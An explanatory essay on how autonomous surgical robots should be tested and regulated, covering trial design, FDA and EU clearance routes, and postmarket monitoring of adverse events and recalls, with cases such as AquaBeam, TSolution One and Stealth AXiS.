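Most of the more recent human studies of autonomy are small or have no comparison group. K T, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Gap Balancing Technique With Functional Alignment in Total Knee Arthroplasty*, describe 624 knee replacements in India with Cuvis, a robot they call fully autonomous. The series included only 360 patients, at least 264 of whom had both knees replaced, so the 624 knees are not independent cases. A series of this size can reveal common problems, but it can't show whether the patients would have done as well without the robot.

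Robotic cataract surgery is at stage 1. In October 2025, the surgeon Uday Devgan used Polaris, a robot made by Horizon Surgical Systems, to perform the first robotic cataract operations in people. Devgan sat at a cockpit with controls and a 3D view of the eye. The robot made small incisions in the cornea and removed the clouded lens, and Devgan and another ophthalmologist then implanted the artificial one, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellow Performs World-First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025).

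Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports ten operations performed with a robot. Devgan fully controlled the robot in five and combined control with supervision in the other five. The study is therefore mainly evidence about a surgeon working through a robot. To learn anything about autonomy from the second five, an assessor would need to know which movements the robot made under supervision and how often Devgan intervened.

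Devgan reported no complications and excellent vision. With ten patients, the true complication rate could still be as high as 26 percent, and with five, as high as 45 percent. Horizon has also changed the robot, which by June 2026 had improved AI and a second arm for working inside the eye. The company is aiming for full automation under a surgeon's supervision. The ten operations can guide that work, but they can't count as operations by the new system.

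### Stopping rules

Every trial of a risky treatment needs a rule for stopping early. For an autonomous robot, the rule should cover machine failures as well as patient injuries, because a surgeon who takes over in time can prevent a failure from injuring the patient. In the hip trial, 18 percent of the robotic operations were converted to manual surgery. If that were the true conversion rate, a rule to pause after a third conversion within the first 20 robotic operations would have a 73 percent chance of pausing the trial, compared with only about 8 percent if the true rate were 5 percent.

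Some events, such as the robot clipping the wrong duct, should pause the trial at all sites the first time they happen. Every copy of the software may repeat the mistake on a patient with similar anatomy, whereas one surgeon's mistake may not make other surgeons any more likely to make it. The trial should stay paused until the developers can explain the error.

Guzman and colleagues want large, multi-phase clinical trials before autonomous systems reach the market. Their table gives the minimum number of operations only as "X", and no single number could suit every robot.

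### Learning curves

With most new operations, early patients do worse because the surgeon is still learning. With an autonomous robot, surgeons no longer need to learn the movements, but they still have to learn how to register the patient, choose suitable cases and take over from the robot.

According to Medical Dialogues, operating time in the TSolution One trial fell from 49 minutes in the first three cases to about 37 after 10 to 12 cases, while alignment and complications did not change. But eight surgeons shared the 115 patients, an average of about 14 each, so few operations took place after the learning period, and a modest improvement in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

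Trial organisers can require each team to complete a fixed number of robotic operations before enrolling patients in the randomised comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, since the surgeons may have done the conventional operation a thousand times. The published results should still include the practice cases, because they show what the first patients at any new hospital will face. In *VELYS robotic‐assisted total knee arthroplasty*, Alton, Severson and colleagues (2025) deliberately studied the first operations with a knee robot at five sites.

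Developers, like surgeons, learn during a trial. *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems* notes that the IDEAL guidance for robots recommends transparent records of changes to the device. If a team updates the software halfway through a trial and results improve, readers need those records to tell whether the surgeons or the software got better.

### Blinding

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, list the lack of blinding among the reasons randomised trials of robots are difficult, along with cost, strong preferences and devices that change before a trial can finish. The surgeon knows whether a robot is being used, but the WATER trial blinded the patients and those who assessed them. This is often possible when patients are under anaesthetic and the wounds look alike.

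Blinding matters most for outcomes that involve judgement, such as pain and satisfaction. Patients may report less pain if they are excited about robotic surgery and more if they are frightened of it. Whoever measures alignment on the X-ray should not know whether a surgeon or a robot cut the bone. Surgeons can't be blinded, so the protocol should specify in advance when they may convert to manual surgery. Otherwise, sceptical surgeons will convert earlier than enthusiastic ones.

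### Consent to an action nobody will check

Patients usually agree to an operation on the understanding that a surgeon is responsible for each movement. If the robot is autonomous, the statement "a surgeon will supervise at all times" may be true and still mislead them. The Nuffield Department of Surgical Sciences lists informed consent, accountability and trust in autonomous systems among the new ethical questions that robots raise for patients. A dispute over what a patient should have been told about the robot ROBODOC reached the German courts.

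The trial team could explain a milling robot honestly to patients in a few sentences. The robot will cut the bone according to a plan the surgeon has approved. The surgeon can stop it at any time but can't see an error of half a millimetre, so nobody will check each cut as the robot makes it. The team will measure the result afterwards, when it may be too late to replace bone the robot has removed.

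The patient should also learn how many people have had the operation with this version of the software, how often surgeons had to take over, and what a takeover would involve. At stage 1, there may have been no earlier patients. A patient can reasonably accept that, but not if the consent form presents several hundred operations with an earlier version as the robot's record.

Patients in a blinded trial must also agree not to be told whether the robot operated on them. If the robot fails and the surgeon switches to another technique, someone has to decide whether to tell the patient at once. The simplest solution is for the treating team to tell the patient whenever the failure affects care, while a separate team that remains blinded collects the outcomes.

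### Choosing the comparator and end point

An assessor can work through the design of a trial in this order.

1. Name the decision that the trial should inform. A hospital choosing whether to buy a robot needs a different comparison from an engineer choosing whether to let it act alone.
2. Compare the robot with the operation that the same patients would otherwise have, performed during the same period by surgeons who are good at it. Assign patients at random. Published results from earlier years are a poor substitute, as the TSolution One trial shows.
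3. Choose a main end point that a patient would notice, and follow patients long enough for early differences to fade. In the hip trial, this took two years.
4. Add an end point for harm that includes tissue outside the robot's plan. For each structure the instruments pass or the team moves aside, ask what the patient would experience if it were damaged. That question would have pointed to the gluteus medius.
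5. Measure the tolerance, the number of takeovers and the time as well, but do not let them stand in for the patient's result.

The third step is difficult when the most important harm is rare. A trial designed to show that a clipping robot halves bile duct injuries could need more than 15,000 patients in each group. A more realistic trial might use all serious complications within 90 days as its main end point, treat any bile duct injury by the robot as a reason to pause, and leave the comparison of injury rates to a registry. The investigators should then report that the trial did not show that the robot causes fewer bile duct injuries.

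### Testing the autonomous function or the whole package

A robot is usually introduced with a new scan, new planning software and sometimes a new surgical technique. If the robotic group does better, any of these could be the reason. Listing everything that differs between the groups shows what a trial tested.

*Functional alignment with robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty* compared 30 robotic knee replacements with 15 conventional ones. The robotic group also had a different target for leg alignment, so that group's lower early pain could come from the robot, the target or both. *Functional Versus Mechanical Alignment in Robotic-Assisted Primary Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Zin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised trials in which both groups had robotic surgery and only the target differed. Those trials test the choice of target and provide no evidence for or against the robot.

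| Comparison | What a difference could come from |
|---|---|
| Robot with a new plan against conventional surgery with the usual plan | The robot, the plan, the imaging or any combination |
| Robot with a new plan against the same robot with the usual plan | The plan |
| Robot against conventional surgery, with the same scan and plan | The robot, including its autonomy |
| Robot acting alone against the same robot steered by a surgeon, with the same scan and plan | The autonomous function |

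Developers of autonomous robots most need to compare the robot acting alone with the same robot steered by a surgeon. Without this comparison, they may credit autonomy with a benefit that comes from a steadier instrument, which seemed to explain most of the advantage that ARISE, an eye-injection robot, had over surgery by hand. A trial with three groups (conventional surgery, the robot steered by a surgeon, and the robot acting alone) could measure the effects of the steadier instrument and of autonomy in patients.

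Some robots can't be split up this way. A surgeon could hardly steer AquaBeam's jet through the same pattern by hand at the same speed, so WATER tested the waterjet, the ultrasound planning and the automatic movement together. The combined result is enough for a man choosing between two operations, but it would not support a claim that automatic control is safer than a surgeon's control. If a company later replaced the surgeon's outline of the prostate with one drawn by software, it would need a new trial of that step.

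## Getting a device cleared by regulators

Software already does part of the planning for waterjet surgery. HYDROS, a newer robot from AquaBeam's maker, PROCEPT BioRobotics, marks the edge of the prostate on the ultrasound image and proposes where cutting should start and end. The surgeon can adjust the marks, according to Innolitics. The FDA cleared HYDROS in August 2024. Innolitics' account of the clearance describes non-clinical testing but mentions no clinical study or performance figures for the AI feature.

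US law did not necessarily require a trial of the new planning step, although running one would be good science. For most surgical robots, the FDA asks whether the device is equivalent to one already on the market. A device can pass that test without anyone showing that each new function helps patients.

### The American routes to market

*Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), by the deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, describes the regulatory routes. The FDA puts devices into Class I, II or III according to risk, and the class largely determines what the manufacturer has to show.

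| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, called the predicate, is already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate |
| De Novo classification | The risk is low or moderate, but no predicate exists | General rules, plus special ones written for this type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
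| Premarket approval (PMA) | The risk is high (Class III) | Direct evidence that the device itself is safe and effective |

To be substantially equivalent to an existing device, a new device must have the same intended use. It can differ technically, but the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A successful De Novo request creates a new device type with its own requirements, called special controls. The device can then serve as a predicate for later devices of that type, which must meet the same controls.

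Of the 49 surgical robots in the review by Lee and colleagues, 44 reached the market through 510(k) and five through De Novo. The FDA treats all of them as Class II, or moderate risk. The precedent dates from 1993, when the agency cleared AESOP, a camera-holding robot, as Class II.

The 19 robots with clinical data included 13 of the 42 that the surgeon controls throughout, three of the four at level 2 and all three at level 3. The more autonomous robots had clinical data more often, but seven robots at levels 2 and 3 are too few to establish a pattern. The studies also differed greatly in design. AquaBeam had a blinded randomised trial, while TSolution One's knee application had a study of a single group of patients, whose results were compared with old published ones.

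FDA summaries may also leave out functions that matter to an assessor. Lee and colleagues found two robots whose FDA documents mentioned machine learning, and three more whose makers advertised it but whose FDA summaries did not mention it. One of the three was ARTAS, the hair-transplant robot at level 3. Anyone filling in a table of functions should compare the summary with the sales material and ask the manufacturer about every difference.

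### The premise that the surgeon is in control

Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical device". Its discussion paper *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) describes machines that let a surgeon control and move instruments through small incisions. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* says these machines are "not actually" robots, because none can operate without direct human control.

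This fits da Vinci well. If the surgeon makes every movement, reviewers can concentrate on whether the machine reproduces those movements reliably, and hospitals on training. It does not fit a machine that mills a thigh bone while the surgeon watches. The wording used for such robots describes something weaker than direct control. The FDA's definition of one type of hip-replacement robot, reproduced in Innolitics' *Orthopedic Computer Controlled Surgical System*, refers to carrying out surgical movements "under user supervision". TSolution One's intended use is to implement the plan "under the direction of the surgeon".

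TSolution One's legal category fits it even less well. It is classed as a stereotaxic instrument, which the regulation describes as a rigid frame for positioning probes in the brain, spinal cord or other parts of the nervous system. A robot that cuts knees is in this class only because each device in the chain between them resembled an earlier one. The regulation places these instruments in Class II but, unlike AquaBeam's, lists no special controls for a machine that removes tissue by itself.

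The agency's language is changing. Agler classes robotic surgical systems with "autonomous assistance features" as autonomous medical devices and cites Maestro, which moves the camera by itself to keep an instrument in view. In the presentation, Agler also warns that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it, a risk that direct control would rule out.

### What the FDA required for AquaBeam

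AquaBeam had no predicate device, so PROCEPT used the De Novo route. Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System* reproduces the FDA's unusually informative summary of the decision.

In bench tests, engineers checked the length, speed and angle of the jet's movements and the jet's ability to cut potatoes, which stood in for prostate tissue. The company then treated eight beagles in procedures lasting 40 to 84 seconds. Researchers examined two dogs immediately and the others after up to eight weeks. No dog had active bleeding during or after the procedure. In the two dogs examined immediately, the outer capsule of the prostate was intact and the tissue beyond the cut looked normal.

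The clinical evidence came from the WATER trial. To show that the waterjet was no worse than standard surgery, the trial had to rule out a disadvantage of 4.7 points or more on the symptom scale. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.4 points worse to 4.0 points better. The trial also had to rule out a complication rate 10 percentage points higher than that of standard surgery, and the entire confidence interval showed a lower rate with the waterjet.

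The surgeon identifies landmarks on a live ultrasound image and uses them to plan the cut. The planning unit sends the settings to the console, and cutting begins when the surgeon presses a foot pedal. The surgeon therefore approves the plan once, before cutting starts, and after that can only watch progress on a screen, adjust the power or stop the jet.

The special controls require clinical testing, evidence from animals that the jet spares neighbouring tissue, measurements of its targeting accuracy, and a software hazard analysis. Doctors must also learn how to override or stop the cutting. But no control requires evidence that trained doctors stop it in time when something goes wrong.

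Surprisingly, the FDA later imposed more requirements on MIRA, a miniature bowel surgery robot that surgeons control by hand, than it had on AquaBeam. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* reproduces the 2024 De Novo order. MIRA's maker had to test whether people could use the robot safely, study more patients after launch, and report complaints and injuries every year. It may supply the robot only to hospitals that run a training programme. AquaBeam is plainly the more autonomous of the two, so the difference probably reflects six years of change in FDA practice. The MIRA order shows that the agency can attach demanding conditions without using premarket approval.

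### How a chain of predicates admits large changes

Standard 510(k) letters still refer to devices on the market before May 28, 1976, when the law that created the system was enacted. In practice, a company usually cites a much newer device, which was itself cleared by citing an earlier one. Lee and colleagues describe "predicate creep", in which changes from one clearance to the next add up to a far more complex machine.

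The waterjet robots show how successive clearances can shift a decision from the surgeon to the machine. In 2017 the surgeon identified the landmarks. HYDROS, introduced in 2024, has software that proposes them. The FDA (2025) cleared the next version, which has an updated AI model, in October 2025. Its predicate was the 2024 version, according to Innolitics' *HYDROS Robotic System*. The jet and the disease are the same as before, but the machine now generates the option. The WATER trial tested plans that surgeons made, so it provides no evidence of how often surgeons notice and correct a landmark that software has misplaced.

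TSolution One was cleared for hips before knees. Innolitics' copy of the 2019 knee summary lists the hip version as the predicate and describes the two as the "same" in imaging, planning workstation, robotic arm and stop button. THINK Surgical argued that knees raised no new types of question about safety or effectiveness, but it still ran the 115-patient trial. It was right to do so, because hip operations provide little evidence about the ligaments around a knee. Four more clearances followed by April 2021, according to Innolitics' list of related devices. One follow-on application added three more knee implant systems.

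Such small steps are often sensible. A new randomised trial for every compatible implant would be expensive and provide little new information. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared an AquaBeam with unchanged technology. PROCEPT relied on its existing test data, and repeating the tests would probably have added little.

Each device needs to resemble only its predicate, so small differences can add up over successive clearances. If reviewers treat a 0.2 mm loss of accuracy as negligible, then after five clearances a robot could be 1 mm less accurate than the one in the trial. An assessor can avoid this by comparing the current version's measurements and table of functions directly with those of the version used on patients in the trial.

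### Stealth AXiS and its screw plans

On February 12, the FDA (2026) cleared Medtronic's Stealth AXiS Surgical System for spine operations. Surgeons use it to place pedicle screws, which run through a narrow bridge of bone beside the spinal canal. The system's AI planning software proposes a position for the screw, and an optional robotic arm called Autopilot lines up a tool guide with the planned path.

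That software compares possible screw positions with positions chosen by experts and picks the most similar. A second network outlines the vertebrae on the scan. The experts whose choices trained the software were Medtronic's "Surgical Support Technicians". A high score would therefore show that the software plans like a technician, which may be adequate, but not that patients do well with those plans.

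The published summary reports the following evidence.

| What was in question | Evidence in the summary |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of position | Average error of no more than 2.0 mm and 2.0° in a demanding configuration |
| Use by surgical staff | Representative users tried the system on cadavers |
| AI screw plans | Tests on scans from sites that had supplied no training data, covering different vertebrae and surgical approaches |
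| AI outlines of vertebrae | Comparison with outlines that clinicians had reviewed |
| Results in patients | A review of published studies of two earlier Medtronic systems in adolescents |

Separating the test scans by site was good practice because it prevents the software from scoring well merely by recognising a hospital's scanner. But the summary does not include a success rate for the screw plans, so readers cannot tell how often the software would have misplaced a screw. The accuracy figures are averages, so individual errors can be larger. On a 50 mm screw, a 2° error alone moves the tip by about 1.7 mm.

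The surgeon has to review and approve the plan, and may change or reject it. The safety of the planning function therefore depends on surgeons noticing bad plans. The summary describes no test in which surgeons were given deliberately bad plans, although cadaver sessions could have included one.

Medtronic has locked both AI models, so they do not learn from new patients, and the FDA's record shows no authorised plan for preapproved software changes. *Robot marks shift to more connected spine surgery* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that surgeons in Virginia had performed the first operation with Autopilot by April 2026. The clinic praised Autopilot's accuracy and safety, but one operation is not enough to establish either.

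### A dispute over robotic mastectomy

The most heated recent argument about clearance concerns the da Vinci SP, a robot that works through a single incision and is not autonomous. On December 15, 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared it for nipple-sparing mastectomy, an operation to treat or prevent cancer in which the surgeon removes the breast tissue but keeps the nipple and skin.

Intuitive Surgical asked only to add the breast operation to the label of an unchanged robot. The predicate, meaning the already cleared device used for comparison, was the same machine. It had been cleared most recently for removing tissue through the anus, and before that for bowel, chest, throat and urological surgery. The company submitted results from a test on one cadaver and from a randomised trial with 26 patients in the robotic group and 27 in the open-surgery group.

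| Outcome | da Vinci SP | Open surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 1 of 26 | 6 of 27 |
| Breasts with cancer cells at or near the edge of the removed tissue | 4 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Average mastectomy time per breast | 128 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Switched from robotic to open surgery | 0 | Not applicable |

The robot looks better on serious adverse events, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Intuitive concluded that the two methods were comparable in the short term and that the new use did not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

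In *Citizen Petition*, Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon (2026) asked the FDA to withdraw the new use on behalf of a patient-safety group, Harmed Americans for Reform in Medical-Device Safety. They mainly argue that a cancer operation has to be judged by recurrence and survival, which 53 patients with short follow-up cannot show. They point out that the FDA warned about this gap in 2019 and 2021, then removed the warnings from its website in 2024. They also note that a former senior FDA official now works for Intuitive, but present no evidence that this affected the decision.

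The petition also objects that the FDA cleared the use while the trial was still running. The American Society of Breast Surgeons (ASBrS, 2026) confirms that the trial ended before reaching its planned enrolment because of the clearance, although the investigators will follow the patients for five years. A copy of the registry entry on Syfrah gives the target as 204 patients. A separate trial of preventive mastectomy stopped recruiting two days after the clearance, according to DataLookout's *Robotic-Assisted da Vinci System Prophylactic Nipple-Sparing Mastectomy*.

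The decision was at least consistent with earlier ones. *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* explains that the FDA cleared robots for hysterectomy, prostatectomy and bowel removal, all common in cancer patients, based on 30 days of follow-up. It distinguishes between clearing a robot for an operation and finding that the robot treats cancer effectively. The distinction is clear in law, but it will mean little to a woman having the operation because she has breast cancer.

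The petitioners are right about the evidence. The same FDA page mentions reports that women with cervical cancer survived less often after minimally invasive surgery than after open surgery, while other reports found no difference. Good results at 30 days could not have settled that question, and finishing the trial would probably not have settled it for mastectomy. If cancer returned in 5 percent of patients after open surgery and 10 percent after robotic surgery, a trial would need about 430 patients per group to detect the difference reliably, more than four times as many as planned. A large registry with long follow-up, required as a condition of the clearance, would have addressed the petition's main concern better than the original trial.

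Relying on early results in the same way would be riskier for an autonomous robot. With only 30 days of follow-up, the ROBODOC hip trial could have shown that the implants were placed accurately but missed much of what later happened to the patients.

### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Above class I, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the evidence that a device complies; the manufacturer's own declaration is not enough. Powered devices that deliver energy to treat a patient are normally in class IIa, or in IIb if the energy is potentially hazardous.

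Rule 22 of the regulation puts some autonomous machines in class III, namely powered treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule's examples are automated defibrillators and closed-loop systems, which measure the patient's condition and adjust the treatment in response, as some insulin pumps do.

A milling robot that follows a surgeon's plan probably falls outside Rule 22, because its arm constantly corrects its own position but does not diagnose anything. The gallbladder robot is harder to classify. It identifies a duct from camera images and acts on the result, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether recognising anatomy counts as diagnosis. Still, classification under the rule depends on what the machine decides, which is a better guide to the evidence needed than its resemblance to an older machine.

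Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation. One exception is for a manufacturer that modifies its own device, if the new version is equivalent to the old one and the existing clinical evidence is sufficient. A company that wants to rely on a competitor's device needs a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical documents. This makes long chains of predicates between rival companies much harder to build than in the United States.

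The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for human oversight. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. Under Article 14, the designers of a high-risk system must ensure that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state.

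The last requirement is valuable in surgery because a robot that simply freezes can tear an artery. Overriding the robot is harder. A surgeon can reject a proposed clip if the robot waits for approval, but nobody can override a single laser pulse. Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, so a manufacturer could argue that approving the plan and limiting the dose are enough. It should support that argument with tests of which errors supervisors catch, because a stop button shows only that the robot can be stopped.

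The act also may not cover every autonomous robot. It defines AI by the ability to infer how to produce outputs, which would include a robot that learned from videos but might not include a milling robot that only follows a programmed path. As adopted, the act applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check the dates in the current text.

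### What a more autonomous robot would face

A company that wants to sell the learned clipping robot in the United States could file a 510(k) citing da Vinci as the predicate, since surgeons already use da Vinci to clip the same duct. A strict reviewer should refuse it, because with da Vinci the surgeon chooses the duct. The learned robot would make that choice itself, and whether it chooses correctly is a new question of safety.

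The robot could then go through De Novo if special controls could reduce the risk enough. These controls might include a trial, tests with unusual anatomy, an independent monitor, and proof that surgeons stop the robot when it is about to clip the wrong duct. If the FDA decided that no special controls were sufficient, the robot would need premarket approval (PMA). Agler warns companies that adding autonomy can turn a Class II device into one that needs a PMA, and advises them to consult the agency early. A company can usually get written feedback on its plans from the FDA within 70 days.

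Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 will need premarket approval, which would be more rigorous but take longer and cost more. They worry that small companies would stay out of a market that large ones could still enter, and that specialties with few patients would fall further behind. The delay can also harm patients if the robot would give them a better operation than the one they would otherwise have.

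The FDA's review may cause less delay than people expect. The agency took 135 days to clear Stealth AXiS, 248 to classify AquaBeam, and 267 to process the application for the unchanged AquaBeam. Most of the extra time under a stricter route would go into collecting evidence, much of which patients need whichever route the company takes. PROCEPT ran a randomised trial under De Novo as a new entrant. Autonomous machines can also get premarket approval, as the lasers that reshape the cornea did in the 1990s.

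Premarket approval is easier to justify when a robot selects an irreversible action, an error could seriously injure the patient, and the surgeon cannot reliably stop the robot. Requiring it for every robot above a certain level of autonomy would be too crude, because the levels are disputed and do not measure harm. Low-risk functions, such as moving a camera, could keep the easier route. The choice of route can also affect an injured patient's ability to sue.

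Another concern is that a robot making its own decisions would be practising medicine, which the FDA generally does not regulate. Lee and colleagues want medical societies to help decide how to evaluate such robots. The FDA could still regulate them, since it already oversees implanted devices that correct abnormal heart rhythms, which Agler gives as an example of autonomous medical devices. But robots have no equivalent of the examinations surgeons must pass or the licences they can lose, so it is unclear who would test a robot's clinical judgement if the FDA's reviewers did not.

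The limit on the FDA's authority matters more once the robot is in a hospital, because doctors may use a cleared device for purposes it wasn't cleared for. The FDA reported that surgeons were using robots to treat and prevent cancer, although it had authorised none specifically for that. A surgeon could likewise start a clipping robot on a badly inflamed gallbladder that its label excludes. A surgeon using da Vinci would still guide each movement with their own skill, but an autonomous robot would be working outside the conditions in which it was tested. Its designers should therefore make it check for those conditions and start only if they are met.

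## Watching performance after release

TSolution One reached the US market for knee replacement after a trial of 115 operations, and AquaBeam reached it after a trial in which about 120 men were treated with the waterjet. If a robot has a fault that injures one patient in 2,000, a trial of that size has about a 6 percent chance of including at least one such injury. If hospitals then use the robot 10,000 times a year, the fault will injure about five patients a year.

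Routine use includes conditions that the trial left out. Surgeons operate on sicker patients, hospitals replace their scanners, the robot's cables wear, and the manufacturer changes the software. A failure that never appeared in the trial may be common under one of these conditions.

Some events, such as a clip on the wrong duct, need investigating every time, just as they would pause a trial. Other harms, such as bleeding, also occur in well-performed operations, so investigators have to count them and check whether the rate has risen.

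### What to record

Ordinary hospital records are a poor basis for monitoring surgical robots after release. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* notes that surgeons dictate their reports from memory and tend to leave out what went wrong. Adverse events occur during about 2 percent of operations, but hospitals under-report them, and near misses do not appear in the records. Some hospitals have installed the OR Black Box, which records video, sound and the patient's vital signs together. Analysts found a median of 20 errors per operation in its recordings.

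An autonomous robot can record much of what investigators need by itself.

| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Video, instrument movements and sensor readings, on one clock | What did the robot do, and what could its cameras see? |
| Plan and registration check | Was the plan wrong, or did the robot depart from it? |
| Software version and settings | Which other patients had the same version? |
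| Monitor alarms, including those staff dismissed | Did the monitor miss the danger, or did people ignore it? |
| Stops and takeovers, with the reason | How often does a surgeon prevent harm? |
| Outcome after 30 days and after a year or more | Did harm appear later? |

The robot should keep these records for uneventful operations too, because calculating a failure rate requires the total number of operations. The software version is easy to overlook. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Surgical Theater* (2025) identifies a recalled spine navigation product by its version, SPR.1.2.0, so a hospital that had not recorded the version could not tell which of its patients the recall concerned.

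The manufacturer needs the technical data to find faults, but others should have the data too. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, describes 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one event. The company may well be right, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

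In a better arrangement, the hospital would keep the full recording and send the technical data to the manufacturer. An independent registry would receive a short record of every operation, without names, and could demand the full recording after a serious event. This would be hard to set up today. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* notes that hospital systems handle large amounts of video poorly and that the law on sharing it is unclear. Hospitals with clear policies and incentives, such as training credits for surgeons, collect more useful video.

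### The MAUDE database

Each year the FDA receives more than two million reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Since 1999 it has published these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the database's reports to calculate failure rates, track those rates over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and often nobody has verified that the device caused the harm. The database also doesn't record how often hospitals use each device. One event can appear four times if the hospital, the distributor, the manufacturer and someone reporting voluntarily all submit reports.

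MAUDE is especially ill-suited to autonomous robots. It has no separate field for the software version, and its field for the device's operator has codes for physicians, patients and "device unattended", but none for a machine working under a surgeon's supervision. A reader can't tell whether the surgeon or the robot was in control unless someone explains it in the written description.

In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace MAUDE, and planned to move device reports into the new system by the end of May. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), AEMS should offer device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covers ten years, and should draw graphs automatically. Reporting requirements have not changed, so the graphs will still show the number of reports but not the number of operations.

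Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues made the best-known attempt to get around this problem in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015). They collected 10,624 MAUDE reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. They divided each year's reports by the number of robotic operations, using the manufacturer's figures. Surgeons controlled these robots, so the study is useful here mainly for what it shows about the reports.

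Adverse event reports for surgical robots averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011, and rose to about 1,000 in 2013. But reports of injury and death had stayed at around 83 per 100,000 since 2007. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer's new reporting practices in 2012, along with publicity about safety, may explain a sudden rise in reports of broken instruments. Anyone monitoring the total would have seen failures appear to nearly double, although most of the increase probably came from a change in reporting.

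Individual reports were also often uninformative. Most reports of deaths gave little or no explanation, and 160 events involving an injury were filed as malfunctions or under "other". About 98 percent of reports came from manufacturers and distributors.

### Recalls and reports involving AI

Recalls are stronger evidence than single reports because a company has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. Forty-three percent of these recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported clinical validation.

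*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices. Companies had recalled 43 of them, typically after about 15 months. They recalled 12 percent of products that combined software with hardware, as a robot does, but only 2 percent of standalone software. They also recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study, compared with 2.6 percent of devices with one, but much of that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other features.

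Both studies draw on the FDA's list of AI devices, so they overlap heavily, and most of the devices are for reading medical images. Recalls also depend on how hard a company looks for faults. The most useful finding for monitoring is in a table by Ren and colleagues. About half of the recalled devices (22 of 43) had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice in 18 European countries, so someone waiting for public warnings about them would have had none.

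TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, displays where the surgeon's instruments are inside the patient's head but does not move them. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Reuters found that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. At least ten patients were injured, according to the reports. Two had strokes and are suing.

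The reports rose from about three a year to roughly 25. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation did not change. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any injury. Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits.

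Integra is right that the reports cannot establish a cause, so they also cannot rule out the AI. An investigator would need the number of operations performed with each software version, and recordings that show whether the displayed position was wrong.

### Detecting a rise in serious errors

A hospital that records every operation can test for a rise in errors as results come in. The standard method is Abraham Wald's sequential test. For example, if serious errors normally occur in 1 percent of operations, a hospital could set the test to raise an alarm when the rate doubles to 2 percent, accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing a real doubling.

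The test keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each operation changes it by

- ln(0.02 / 0.01) = +0.693 if there was a serious error
- ln(0.98 / 0.99) = −0.01015 if there was none.

The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94. If the score falls to −2.94, the test ends with the conclusion that the error rate is still 1 percent. One error raises the score about as much as 68 good operations lower it, and five errors within the first 56 operations are enough to trigger the alarm.

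If the true rate is 2 percent, the score rises on average by 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.01015 = 0.00391 per operation. Wald's approximation for the average length of the test is then

(0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94) / 0.00391 ≈ 680 operations.

About 14 patients would suffer a serious error in that time, twice as many as normal. Rarer harms take longer to detect. If bile duct injuries doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 percent, detecting the increase would take about 2,300 operations on average.

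Pooling data shortens the wait. The table assumes that each hospital performs 200 of these operations a year.

| Hospitals sharing data | Operations a year | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.4 years |
| 5 | 1,000 | 8 months |
| 20 | 4,000 | 2 months |
| 100 | 20,000 | 12 days |

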